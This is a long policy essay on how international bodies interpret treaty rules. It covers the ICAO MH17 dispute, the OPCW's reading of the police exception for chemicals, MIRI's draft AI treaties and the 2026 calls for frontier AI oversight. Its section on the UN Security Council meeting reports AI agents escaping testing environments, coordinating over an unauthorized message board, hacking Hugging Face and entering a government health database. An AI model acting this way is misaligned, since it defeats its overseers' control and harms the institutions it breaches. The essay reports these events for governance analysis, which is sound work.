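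Barring the parties from voting helps only a little, because a party's allies can still vote. It can also leave the Council unable to decide. Russia has brought its own case under Article 84, against 37 states that restricted its access to airspace and imposed aviation sanctions after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Each Council member among the 37 loses its vote in that case. But Article 52 of the Convention requires a majority of the Council's members for a decision, which may mean 19 votes out of 36 however many members are disqualified. An ICAO working group revising the dispute rules listed the meaning of "majority" among the points that needed more thought.

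The usual reply is that the Court can correct the Council. In *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, Foysal (2025) argues that the Court will have to re-examine both the law and the facts for the first time in its history. All the earlier appeals concerned preliminary objections, as does one that Iran filed in April 2025 (ICJ, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025). Foysal still wants the Court to defer somewhat to the Council's assessment of evidence, because he warns that Council proceedings would otherwise become a "warm-up exercise".

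The reply is convincing on questions of meaning, because judges can read Articles 3 bis and 89 for themselves and do not have to respect how the diplomats voted. It is less convincing on the facts if the Court takes Foysal's advice, because deferring to the Council would leave Russia's complaint partly unanswered. Russia objects that the Council relied on reports by an international investigation team and the Dutch Safety Board, although the Netherlands, a party to the case, took part in the investigations.

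An appeal also takes time, and more than twelve years after the crash, the Council's ruling on Russia's duties under the Chicago Convention is suspended. In the meantime, other states have trouble using it as guidance. According to Pezzano, ICAO had not published the decision by March 2026, and outsiders could read it only because Russia attached it to its appeal.

### The chemical weapons exception for police

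The OPCW had to deal with a dispute about the limits of a universal ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals as weapons everywhere but leaves states some discretion in policing. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if a state intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The Convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose effects soon wear off, but it does not define law enforcement.

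This left it unclear whether police could use stronger chemicals, such as anesthetics or opioids sprayed into the air to make people unconscious. Russian forces did this in 2002, when they pumped an aerosolized opioid into a Moscow theater to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control, which favors a permissive reading, but the condition about types and quantities favors a stricter one. According to a background note by CBW Events, which follows the OPCW's meetings, the Convention's ambiguous terms "are not there by accident".

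Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers disputes about interpretation, but it doesn't let one state take another to a tribunal against its will. States that disagree must consult each other and try to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They can turn to the OPCW's own organs or, if both sides consent, to the International Court of Justice. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, may offer its help and recommend a deadline. The Conference of the States Parties, where every member has one vote, considers questions about disputes and may assign other organs tasks in settling them. Both bodies may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes it.

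The states that wanted the stricter reading therefore relied on the Conference's general powers in Article VIII. The Conference may decide any matter related to the Convention that the Executive Council brings to it, and it must review scientific developments that could affect how the Convention works. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort. Dando (2020) records that the Executive Council put off a decision on their draft in March 2020. A year later the Council recommended the text, and the Conference adopted it on December 1, 2021.

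The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) draws on a finding by the organization's Scientific Advisory Board that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because they spread unevenly, people react to them differently, and they have to work fast. They do not meet the Convention's definition of a riot control agent, and police use had already caused deaths and permanent harm. The governments in the Conference drew the legal conclusion that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

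The decision is narrow and does not cover other permitted purposes or these chemicals in forms other than aerosols. The Conference also based its reading on the current state of science and asked for regular updates, which left room to revise the reading if the evidence changed.

### A reading that ten states opposed

The vote was 85 to 10, according to the US State Department in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. That easily exceeded the two-thirds majority of members present and voting that the Convention requires on matters of substance when consensus fails. But fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members (OPCW, 2021) voted for the reading. Some of the rest agreed with its aim. The State of Palestine, for example, said it abstained on principle and did not object to the prohibition, in the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the State of Palestine*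 (2021).

Russia voted against the decision. In a 2020 paper that Dando summarizes, it had asked for an extensive study, recommendations on terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and "temporary disabling effect", and then a formal amendment under Article XV. Russia's objection is fair in one respect. If the negotiators left the exception vague because they could not agree, a later majority that removes the vagueness gives some states less than they bargained for. However, a single negative vote defeats an amendment under Article XV, so that procedure would have given Russia a veto. The existing condition about types and quantities also already limited what police could use, so the Conference's decision looks more like an application of that condition than a new rule.

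It is unclear whether the decision binds the ten opponents. It is probably not a subsequent agreement, since that requires the agreement of all the parties. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice refused to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions as subsequent agreements when they lacked the support of all the parties, Japan in particular. Supporters can answer that every member, on joining, accepted the Conference's power to take decisions by a two-thirds vote. But Article VIII does not say that a decision about meaning binds those who voted against it, whereas the North American trade agreement made such decisions binding on its tribunals. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the opponents may not feel constrained.

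The decision still matters in practice. A government that voted for it can hardly claim later that its police may spray such chemicals. The OPCW's bodies are likely to start from the adopted reading if they ever have to judge a case. The Conference also noted that munitions specifically designed to cause harm by releasing these chemicals would be chemical weapons, so a state caught developing them would find it harder to describe the work as policing.

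### What each design required

Both organizations had a treaty in force and a clause that empowered an organ to decide, but a ruling also requires a member that wants an answer enough to accept the diplomatic strain of asking for it. The Chicago Convention took effect in 1947, and its Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute 78 years later. WTO members have an even more explicit power to interpret and have never used it.

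The number of states needed to obtain an interpretation depends on the body's design. Under Article 84, a single government can start a case, and the ICAO Council must then decide it. The decision settles that dispute and, after any appeal, binds the parties. The OPCW's method requires a two-thirds vote and produces a general interpretation that applies to future cases, though its force against the states that opposed it is uncertain.

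If the treaty in the test dispute had a clause like Article 84, State B could bring its complaint about the power grid without other states' support, and State A could neither block the case nor vote on it. If the treaty followed the OPCW's design, State B would have to persuade two thirds of the voting members that human control requires a chance to intervene before the model acts. State A could vote against that reading and keep running its grid as before, arguing that it had never agreed to that reading.

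## Draft treaties for an AI agency on the nuclear model

No treaty has created an AI agency with powers like those of the IAEA or the OPCW. But one group of researchers has drafted such a treaty article by article, so readers can check who would decide what its rules mean.

### Early proposals

The idea gained attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than a human-level system. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

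The post also touched on where a universal floor should end. The three authors wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as "defining what an AI should be allowed to say", to individual countries. This boundary is hard to apply when a case involves both. If a chatbot explains how to make a virus more contagious, the case concerns what an AI may say and possibly existential risk as well. The authors did not propose who would decide such cases.

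As its terms of reference required, a UN advisory body considered an agency the following year, but it decided not to recommend one. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), explains that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments showed little interest in an expensive new organization. The advisers also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. They instead proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

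They left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They wrote that states might have to consider a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, and that AI research might one day need "red lines" like the restrictions on human cloning. But they saw clear limits to the nuclear comparison, because nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, whereas "AI" is an amorphous term. They did not list interpretation among the powers of a stronger institution, although rules about AI would need more interpretation than rules about uranium for this reason.

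### The International Superintelligence Agency

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that believes superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. States would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), but could allow smaller runs at their own discretion.

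The treaty would also require states to keep large clusters of AI chips in declared, monitored sites and would restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to develop. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses and admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Even so, the text shows which organ would hold which power.

Each party has one vote in the Conference of the Parties. The Conference sets overall policy, elects members of the Executive Council and considers compliance matters that the Council reports. It also adopts and revises the annexes, but only on the Council's recommendation. The draft leaves several definitions to these annexes, including the precise definition of an AI chip. It sets a quorum for the Conference but no voting majority, so it is unclear how many votes a change to an annex would need.

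The drafters put the computing thresholds in the treaty's articles to make the text more concrete, but they expect that a real treaty might place such details elsewhere. If negotiators moved the thresholds to an annex, the power to change them would apparently pass from the Council to the Conference, and every party would get a vote.

The Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats but no veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and ten members make a quorum, so six governments could decide. The Council approves changes to technical definitions, including the computing thresholds. It must first seek consensus, but if there is none after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides.

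The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, proposes those changes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The IAEA's Director General has no comparable power.

### Who would interpret the research ban

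The draft expressly gives a power of interpretation only to Research Controls, a division of the Secretariat to which each party sends a representative. The division sorts restricted research into "Controlled", which states must monitor, and "Banned", which they must prevent. It must also "interpret and clarify" the categories and the boundary between them. Researchers, organizations and governments may all put questions to it. By contrast, under the Chicago Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, only states or the treaties' own organs can start the procedures for settling a disputed meaning.

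The draft lacks much of what would make this power workable, including a voting rule for the division, a test for separating controlled research from banned research, and a right of appeal. It also has no clause expressly making the division's interpretations binding. Their binding force probably follows from the duty to prevent whatever the division has classified as banned, but a government with a research program at stake could dispute that.

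The same division can also modify the categories. The Executive Council must approve modifications but not interpretations, so officials who expected to lose a vote could present a modification as an interpretation. The WTO's founding text forbids using interpretations to amend rules, but MIRI's draft has no such ban.

Governments would be similarly tempted to present amendments as changes of definition, because a single party can block an amendment, but a Council majority can change "specific definitions and implementation methods". The draft requires an amendment for fundamental revisions to an article's purpose but does not assign anyone to decide which revisions are fundamental. A Council majority could describe a thousandfold cut in the training limit as a new definition, and a state whose AI industry had to close as a result would object that the cut amounted to a new treaty.

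Article XI covers disputes over possible violations and "ambiguous situations". A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. If this does not resolve the issue, the complaining state may ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. If the Council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The drafters borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its provisions on the International Court of Justice. The article does not bar an accused state from voting on its own case, and it does not require the Council to give reasons.

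These omissions are more serious because a wrong interpretation could do a lot of harm. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft describes these actions as a last resort, and the Council reviews each one for compliance but does not have to approve it beforehand. A state could therefore bomb a data center based on its own reading of the treaty, which the Council might later reject.

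### The coalition draft

MIRI's researchers revised the text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, released in November 2025. The revision keeps the same thresholds but replaces the ISIA and the Conference of the Parties with a coalition. The coalition's Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body sits under it. A shorter conference version, published in July 2026, refers readers to the November report for the treaty's full text.

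| Decision | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Change a computing threshold for more than 30 days | Majority of a 15-member Council | Technical Body, if the US and China both approve |
| Allow a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | ISIA, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve |
| Classify a research project | Research Controls division | Research Controls division, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
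| Find a violation | Majority of the Council | US and China by consensus |
| Amend the treaty | All parties, with no vote against | US and China by consensus |

The drafters wanted an agreement that could change quickly, and they argue that it will be more flexible if fewer parties must agree to each change. Other states could recommend amendments but not vote on them. A state that withdraws must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still take Protective Actions against it. An interpretation agreed by the United States and China would therefore legally bind all the other parties. It is much less certain whether other governments would join on these terms or follow an interpretation they disliked.

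The coalition draft has no way to settle a disagreement between China and the United States over what the treaty means. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Executive Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", and it might be neutral in a dispute between two smaller members. But all the Council's "proactive" decisions require consensus, with no exception for an accused member, so it apparently could not find China or the United States in breach unless that country agreed. Both countries would probably reject a treaty under which others could outvote them, and the WTO lost its appeals court after the United States came to dislike its interpretations. Even so, the Council could not hold the two countries most able to build superintelligence to an interpretation they disputed.

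The revision also changed the research ban. The ISIA draft restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would make models more capable or development more efficient. The coalition draft restricts only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed, and it expressly permits specialized research in fields such as medicine. Scientists would find this much easier to accept. But the new wording is vague rather than general, and Canfil's experiment with national security lawyers suggests that vague wording leaves more room for disagreement.

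The coalition draft also contradicts itself on who may change the research categories. Article VIII lets the Technical Body modify them through the process in Article III. But Article III lists the articles whose definitions the Technical Body may propose to change, and that list no longer includes Article VIII, as it did in the ISIA draft. Article III still mentions restricted research among the thirty-day emergency changes. The omission looks like an oversight, but if the treaty were in force, a state could argue that only temporary changes were allowed.

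### A training run just under the limit

Suppose a company plans a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, 10 percent below the ban's limit, using a new method that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. One estimate cited by the drafters attributes a reduction of that size to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. With older methods, an equally capable model would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than six times the limit and more than the drafters' figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025.

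Inspectors would first check the run's total FLOP. The company must hand over its code and an estimate of that total, which monitoring of the chips can confirm. The run is below 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty does not ban it outright, but it is above 10²², so the company must report it. Two hostile governments could agree on these points. The drafters chose numerical limits to avoid disputes "that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language". They point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

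Even counting compute can require interpretation. Suppose the company follows the main run with two rounds of post-training (further training of an existing model) of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Each round is below the separate post-training cap of 10²³, but together with the main run they total 1.08 × 10²⁴, which is over the general limit. Both drafts define a training run, but neither makes clear whether inspectors should add up successive runs on the same model. Adding them up would fit the treaty's purpose better, although the words "any training run" suggest counting each one separately.

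No measurement of this run can determine whether the treaty permits the new method. The ISIA draft restricts research on the method because it improves efficiency, and Research Controls must decide whether it is controlled or banned. The company could argue that its research is over and that it is only using the result. A critic could reply that a first large run is itself an experiment. The draft does not resolve this, since it restricts research but does not expressly forbid using a new method in a reported run.

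The coalition draft closes this gap by restricting runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques. Inspectors who find an unlisted method must refuse the run. Checking a list is nearly as mechanical as counting, unless the company claims its method is a variation on a listed one. But the Technical Body, which maintains the list, would still have to judge whether a method brings superintelligence closer before adding it.

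A sevenfold saving is easy to judge, since the drafters equate it with about two years of ordinary progress. A 30 percent saving is harder. The drafters estimate that computing needs fall threefold each year on average, and at that rate a 30 percent saving takes about four months. One such saving is hardly dramatic, but six such methods combined would save more than sevenfold, so somebody would have to decide whether to judge each method separately. The company might also say that it is building a tool for diagnosing disease, which the coalition draft encourages. The Technical Body would then have to consider whether the same method could train a general-purpose model.

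The Director-General could avoid these questions by lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP. The run would then be illegal whatever method it used, but so would every other run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, including harmless ones. More cuts would also have to follow. If training became three times more efficient each year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and companies could train it without telling anyone. The drafters restrict research to avoid having to keep lowering the threshold until it reaches ordinary computers.

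### Certifying national regulators

An agency could also leave individual projects to national authorities and judge only how well those authorities oversee them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states whose oversight of civilian AI meets international standards. It would not certify companies or models. Other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the design follows bodies such as ICAO and the International Maritime Organization.

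This would divide interpretation between two levels. A national regulator would decide whether the company's 9 × 10²³ FLOP run was acceptable, and the international organization would decide whether the regulator was strict enough overall. States would keep more discretion than under either MIRI draft, because two regulators could treat the same run differently and both keep their certificates. The organization would still have to decide how much difference the universal floor allowed, and in doing so it would be interpreting the standards, even if it did this through an audit.

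A refusal to certify might also be more effective than a formal ruling, because a government can reject a ruling but cannot make other countries buy its exports. But the import bans would raise their own questions of interpretation. Customs officials would have to decide when a car designed partly with AI counts as containing AI from an uncertified country. An exporting state could challenge a ban at the WTO, and a trade panel might then have to consider what the AI standards require.

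Certification is less suited to the danger that worries MIRI. If one superintelligent system could destroy humanity, a certified regulator could allow that with one bad decision, and withdrawing its certificate afterwards would not help. Certification is more promising for risks that build up gradually, such as unsafe AI in consumer products, because the organization would have time to notice a weak regulator.

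### Objections to the nuclear model

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that an agency like the IAEA could not control AI because the IAEA's methods of safeguarding and verification would not work. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is general-purpose software that developers increasingly design for the mass market, and open-source models make it even harder to contain.

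MIRI proposes monitoring the chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of recent years. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, although their treaty would cover every cluster larger than 16. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The drafters concede that nobody can stop people from using those, so they would prevent large modifications instead.

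This is a reasonable answer for big data centers, where the danger is greatest today. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, so missing a few small clusters would not ruin the treaty unless training became much more efficient. But hidden chips are a problem of verification, not interpretation. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would clearly break the rule if inspectors discovered it, but even perfect monitoring would not settle whether a company's new training method was allowed.

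The objection that AI is hard to define is relevant to interpretation. The drafters acknowledge that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers. A definition limited to machine learning would be too narrow, because researchers could pursue superintelligence by other means. The drafters handle chips better. Since no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, they measure the computing capacity of the whole cluster, so how each chip is classified matters much less.

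That approach does not work for superintelligence itself. Both drafts define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition. The drafts therefore presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so the agency does not have to argue about motives. The presumption does not cover a training run that stays within the limits, such as the company's. The drafters admit that they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict this before training.

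Both kinds of difficulty arise because AI is useful for so many things. A data center can serve hospital patients in the morning and train a new model at night, and inspectors with access to the chips can detect the training. A research project can help doctors and also bring superintelligence closer, and inspectors who know everything about it may still disagree about whether the treaty allows it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that telling benign AI activity from dangerous activity is a challenge for verification. For research, deciding what "dangerous" means is just as much of a challenge.

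Afina and Lewis suggest other models, including the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise its radio regulations at a world conference. Under this approach, all the member states would update the rules together, and officials would have less need to stretch old wording to fit new technology. But the conferences are held only every three or four years. The drafters estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI model would fall at least 27-fold in that time, so somebody would have to interpret the rules between conferences.

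MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter dangerous projects in states that stay outside a treaty. The coalition might well succeed, but it would be relying on its power over supplies, because a state that never joined the treaty has no legal duty to accept the coalition's interpretation of it.

Neither MIRI draft would cover the power grid in the test dispute, because both restrict training and research and generally let states run existing models. If negotiators added a duty of human control, State B could complain to the Executive Council. The Council would decide by majority under the ISIA draft, while the coalition draft would require the United States and China to agree. Under certification, the organization would assess whether State A's regulator properly supervised AI on the grid. If the organization refused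 a certificate, State B could stop buying the electricity.

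## The calls of 2026 for a new oversight body

MIRI's researchers drafted their treaties without a mandate from any government. Governments made their own, far more cautious request in September 2026. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep frontier AI, the most capable models available, under human control. The Finnish president's office published the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on September 21. The office's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The 22 included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

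The Dutch government published the call the next day. By then, the Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

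The call creates no legal duties. The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but a company can drop a test it imposes on itself, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws that would prevent this. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The plan does not give anyone the job of interpreting rules or finding breaches.

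### Standards, verification and thresholds

An institution with these three functions might still end up interpreting rules. If a treaty required developers to keep AI under human control and referred to the institution's standards for the details, whoever wrote those standards would largely decide what "control" meant. But the signatories also want governments and regional organizations to develop common standards. The call does not specify which standard would prevail if, for example, a European one let engineers intervene after the fact and the institution's did not.

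Verification would probably bring less authority. Stanciuc describes the proposed institution as one that would "verify compliance", which would mean judging whether a state or company had followed the rules. The signatories chose the weaker phrase "enable verification". An institution could do that by developing test methods or giving qualified evaluators secure access to models, and leave the conclusions to governments. The IAEA does much more. Its own inspectors gather the evidence, and its Board decides what the evidence means.

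The most interesting function is convening states when a model crosses a threshold, because somebody has to decide that it has. That decision is simple if the threshold is a score on an agreed test, but much harder if it is the ability to give serious help to somebody making a biological weapon. Experts would disagree about how much help is serious and whether a model that refused to help in a test would also refuse outside it, and the model's developer would have a strong interest in the answer.

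The World Health Organization (WHO) shows how such a trigger can work. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General determines whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting the affected state and an expert committee. In July 2022 the Director-General declared mpox an emergency although the committee had not reached a consensus. A declaration leads only to recommendations, which may be why states tolerate one official having this power. States might likewise let an AI institution decide whether a threshold had been crossed if its decision could only lead to a meeting. Such decisions could then shape how governments understood the underlying rules, even if the decisions did not require any government to act.

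### What counts as an incident

Two days after the call appeared, the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

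Recent events had made the subject less theoretical. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the case just as the General Assembly opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

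Several speakers wanted governments to hear about such events sooner. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

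Delangue's proposal needs the least interpretation, because outsiders could read the records and judge for themselves. Amodei's leaves more room for judgment. The hack of Hugging Face would count as an incident under almost any definition, but the Australian case is less clear. A definition based on harm might exclude it if the agent only read statistics, but one based on loss of control would include it if nobody had authorized the access. Even if it counted as an incident, a government might say that it was not significant to *global* security and keep it quiet.

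States already have this problem with nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they agreed to a convention requiring early notification of an accident whose effects across a border "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention does not define this phrase, and the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it applies, just when that state has most reason to play the accident down. Bengio's common definition would leave governments fewer excuses, but they would still need somebody to apply it to events its drafters had not imagined.

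The United States and China have made their own deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow. A two-party deal avoids slow negotiations among 193 states, but it has no neutral member to break a tie. Unless the two governments appoint someone to classify incidents, each will decide whether its own companies' failures qualify, and the other can only protest.

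That may still be useful. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea that had no court or arbitrator. Naval officers from both sides met regularly to review recent encounters and worked out what the rules required in practice. American and Chinese officials could develop a shared understanding of a serious AI incident in the same way. It would not bind other countries, but a later treaty might copy it because most of the companies likely to have such incidents are in the United States or China.

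### The American and Chinese positions

The American government opposes global authority over AI. The day before the Council meeting, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. He said his government would encourage AI and watch it closely, while trying to keep its lead safely and responsibly. At the Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

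The fear of drift has some basis in the history of other organizations. WTO members did not expect the Appellate Body to become the main developer of trade law, and the OPCW's Conference narrowed the police exception despite ten objections. A government that hosts many of the leading AI developers has more to lose from such drift than one that hosts none. An institution that began by convening meetings could eventually restrict what American companies may train, through the votes of states that bear none of the burden.

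This argument is much weaker against the modest functions in the September call. An institution that collects incident reports does not govern anybody, and the United States has itself made a deal with China on incidents. The other side can also point out that the harms reach other countries. Australia did not choose to let an OpenAI agent into its health data, and it had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent. Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted accountable governments to shape those decisions and thought this would require international cooperation.

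China supports a central role for the UN. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to cooperate more closely and to give equal weight to development and safety. China has also founded WAICO in Shanghai, so it does not rely on the UN alone. Supporting the UN also does not mean accepting its interpretation of a rule. When an arbitral tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea in 2016, China called the award null and void. The United States has a similar record. It walked out of a case that Nicaragua brought against it at the International Court of Justice, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

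Russia took a third position at the Council. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. On this view, a treaty could state that human control is necessary but let each state decide almost entirely what that means, so every government could claim to comply.

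France hosted the meeting but had not signed the September call. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, still urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. At the General Assembly, President Emmanuel Macron called for the capacity to audit models without depending on a handful of private companies, and said France would take part in the race to build models.

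The signatories of the September call argue that the risks cross borders and that progress could outrun any government's ability to manage them. They also have a more practical interest, because most of them have no leading AI company and depend on what foreign developers choose to disclose. This is why the call includes access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. An international institution could give Kenya or Moldova test results that neither could easily produce alone. But if the United States and China stayed outside, the institution's rules would not bind the two governments with the most power over frontier developers.

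### What the Security Council could impose

The Security Council is the one international body that could make rules on AI binding on every UN member without a new treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council may determine that something is a threat to the peace (Article 39) and then order sanctions or other measures short of force (Article 41) or military action (Article 42). Article 25 obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their obligations under other treaties.

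France's argument for discussing AI at the Council would help justify a finding under Article 39. France said AI gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council acted on a similar danger in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt "appropriate effective laws" to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

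Resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit terrorists from building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but lets each state decide which laws are appropriate. A committee of the Security Council's members reviews states' reports and arranges help for those that need it, but it cannot punish a state whose laws are weak. The Council could use the same method to require every state to license frontier AI, and could leave the conditions of a license to national law. Bengio called for licensing at the September meeting, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

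Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows the danger of leaving key terms undefined. It ordered all states to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes but did not define terrorism. Governments wrote their own definitions, and human rights experts complained that some of these covered peaceful opponents. An order to prevent "loss of control" over AI would have the same weakness. One government might apply it to a model that copies itself to another server, while a different government might apply it to a chatbot that criticizes the ruling party.

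If states disagreed about what a Council resolution meant, the natural interpreter would be the Council itself. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in 1923 that the authoritative interpretation of a rule belongs to whoever has the power to change it. The Council would give its interpretation by adopting another resolution, which needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member that is a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on, and veto, decisions under Chapter VII.

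The Iraq war is the best-known failure of this system. In 2002 resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". The United States and the United Kingdom argued that Iraq's later breaches revived an authorization to use force from 1990. France and Russia disagreed and wanted the Council to decide. The permanent members could not agree on a further resolution, so the Council had not settled the dispute when the invasion began in March 2003. It would probably also fail to settle a dispute over whether an American or Chinese laboratory had broken an AI resolution.

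The Council could avoid this by giving the power to another body. In 1993 it used Chapter VII to create a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges interpreted the tribunal's statute and ruled on whether the Council had the power to create it. Legally, the Council could set up a panel of judges for AI in the same way, but it would need the permanent members' votes. The United States rejects global governance of AI and Russia wants controls set nationally, so neither is likely to accept judges it could not overrule.

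A narrower resolution is more likely to pass. Xinhua reports that Amodei proposed agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously, and its duty to keep such weapons from terrorists arguably already covers terrorists' use of AI to develop them. The Council could interpret its own rule by saying so, and no permanent member would have to give up any activity it acknowledges.

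The veto would also cause problems after a resolution is adopted. A resolution without an expiry date stays in force until the Council changes it, so one permanent member can block changes to an old rule. This would be a serious defect in a rule containing a computing threshold, because training quickly becomes more efficient. The Council could include an end date, but then one permanent member could block the renewal of a good rule.

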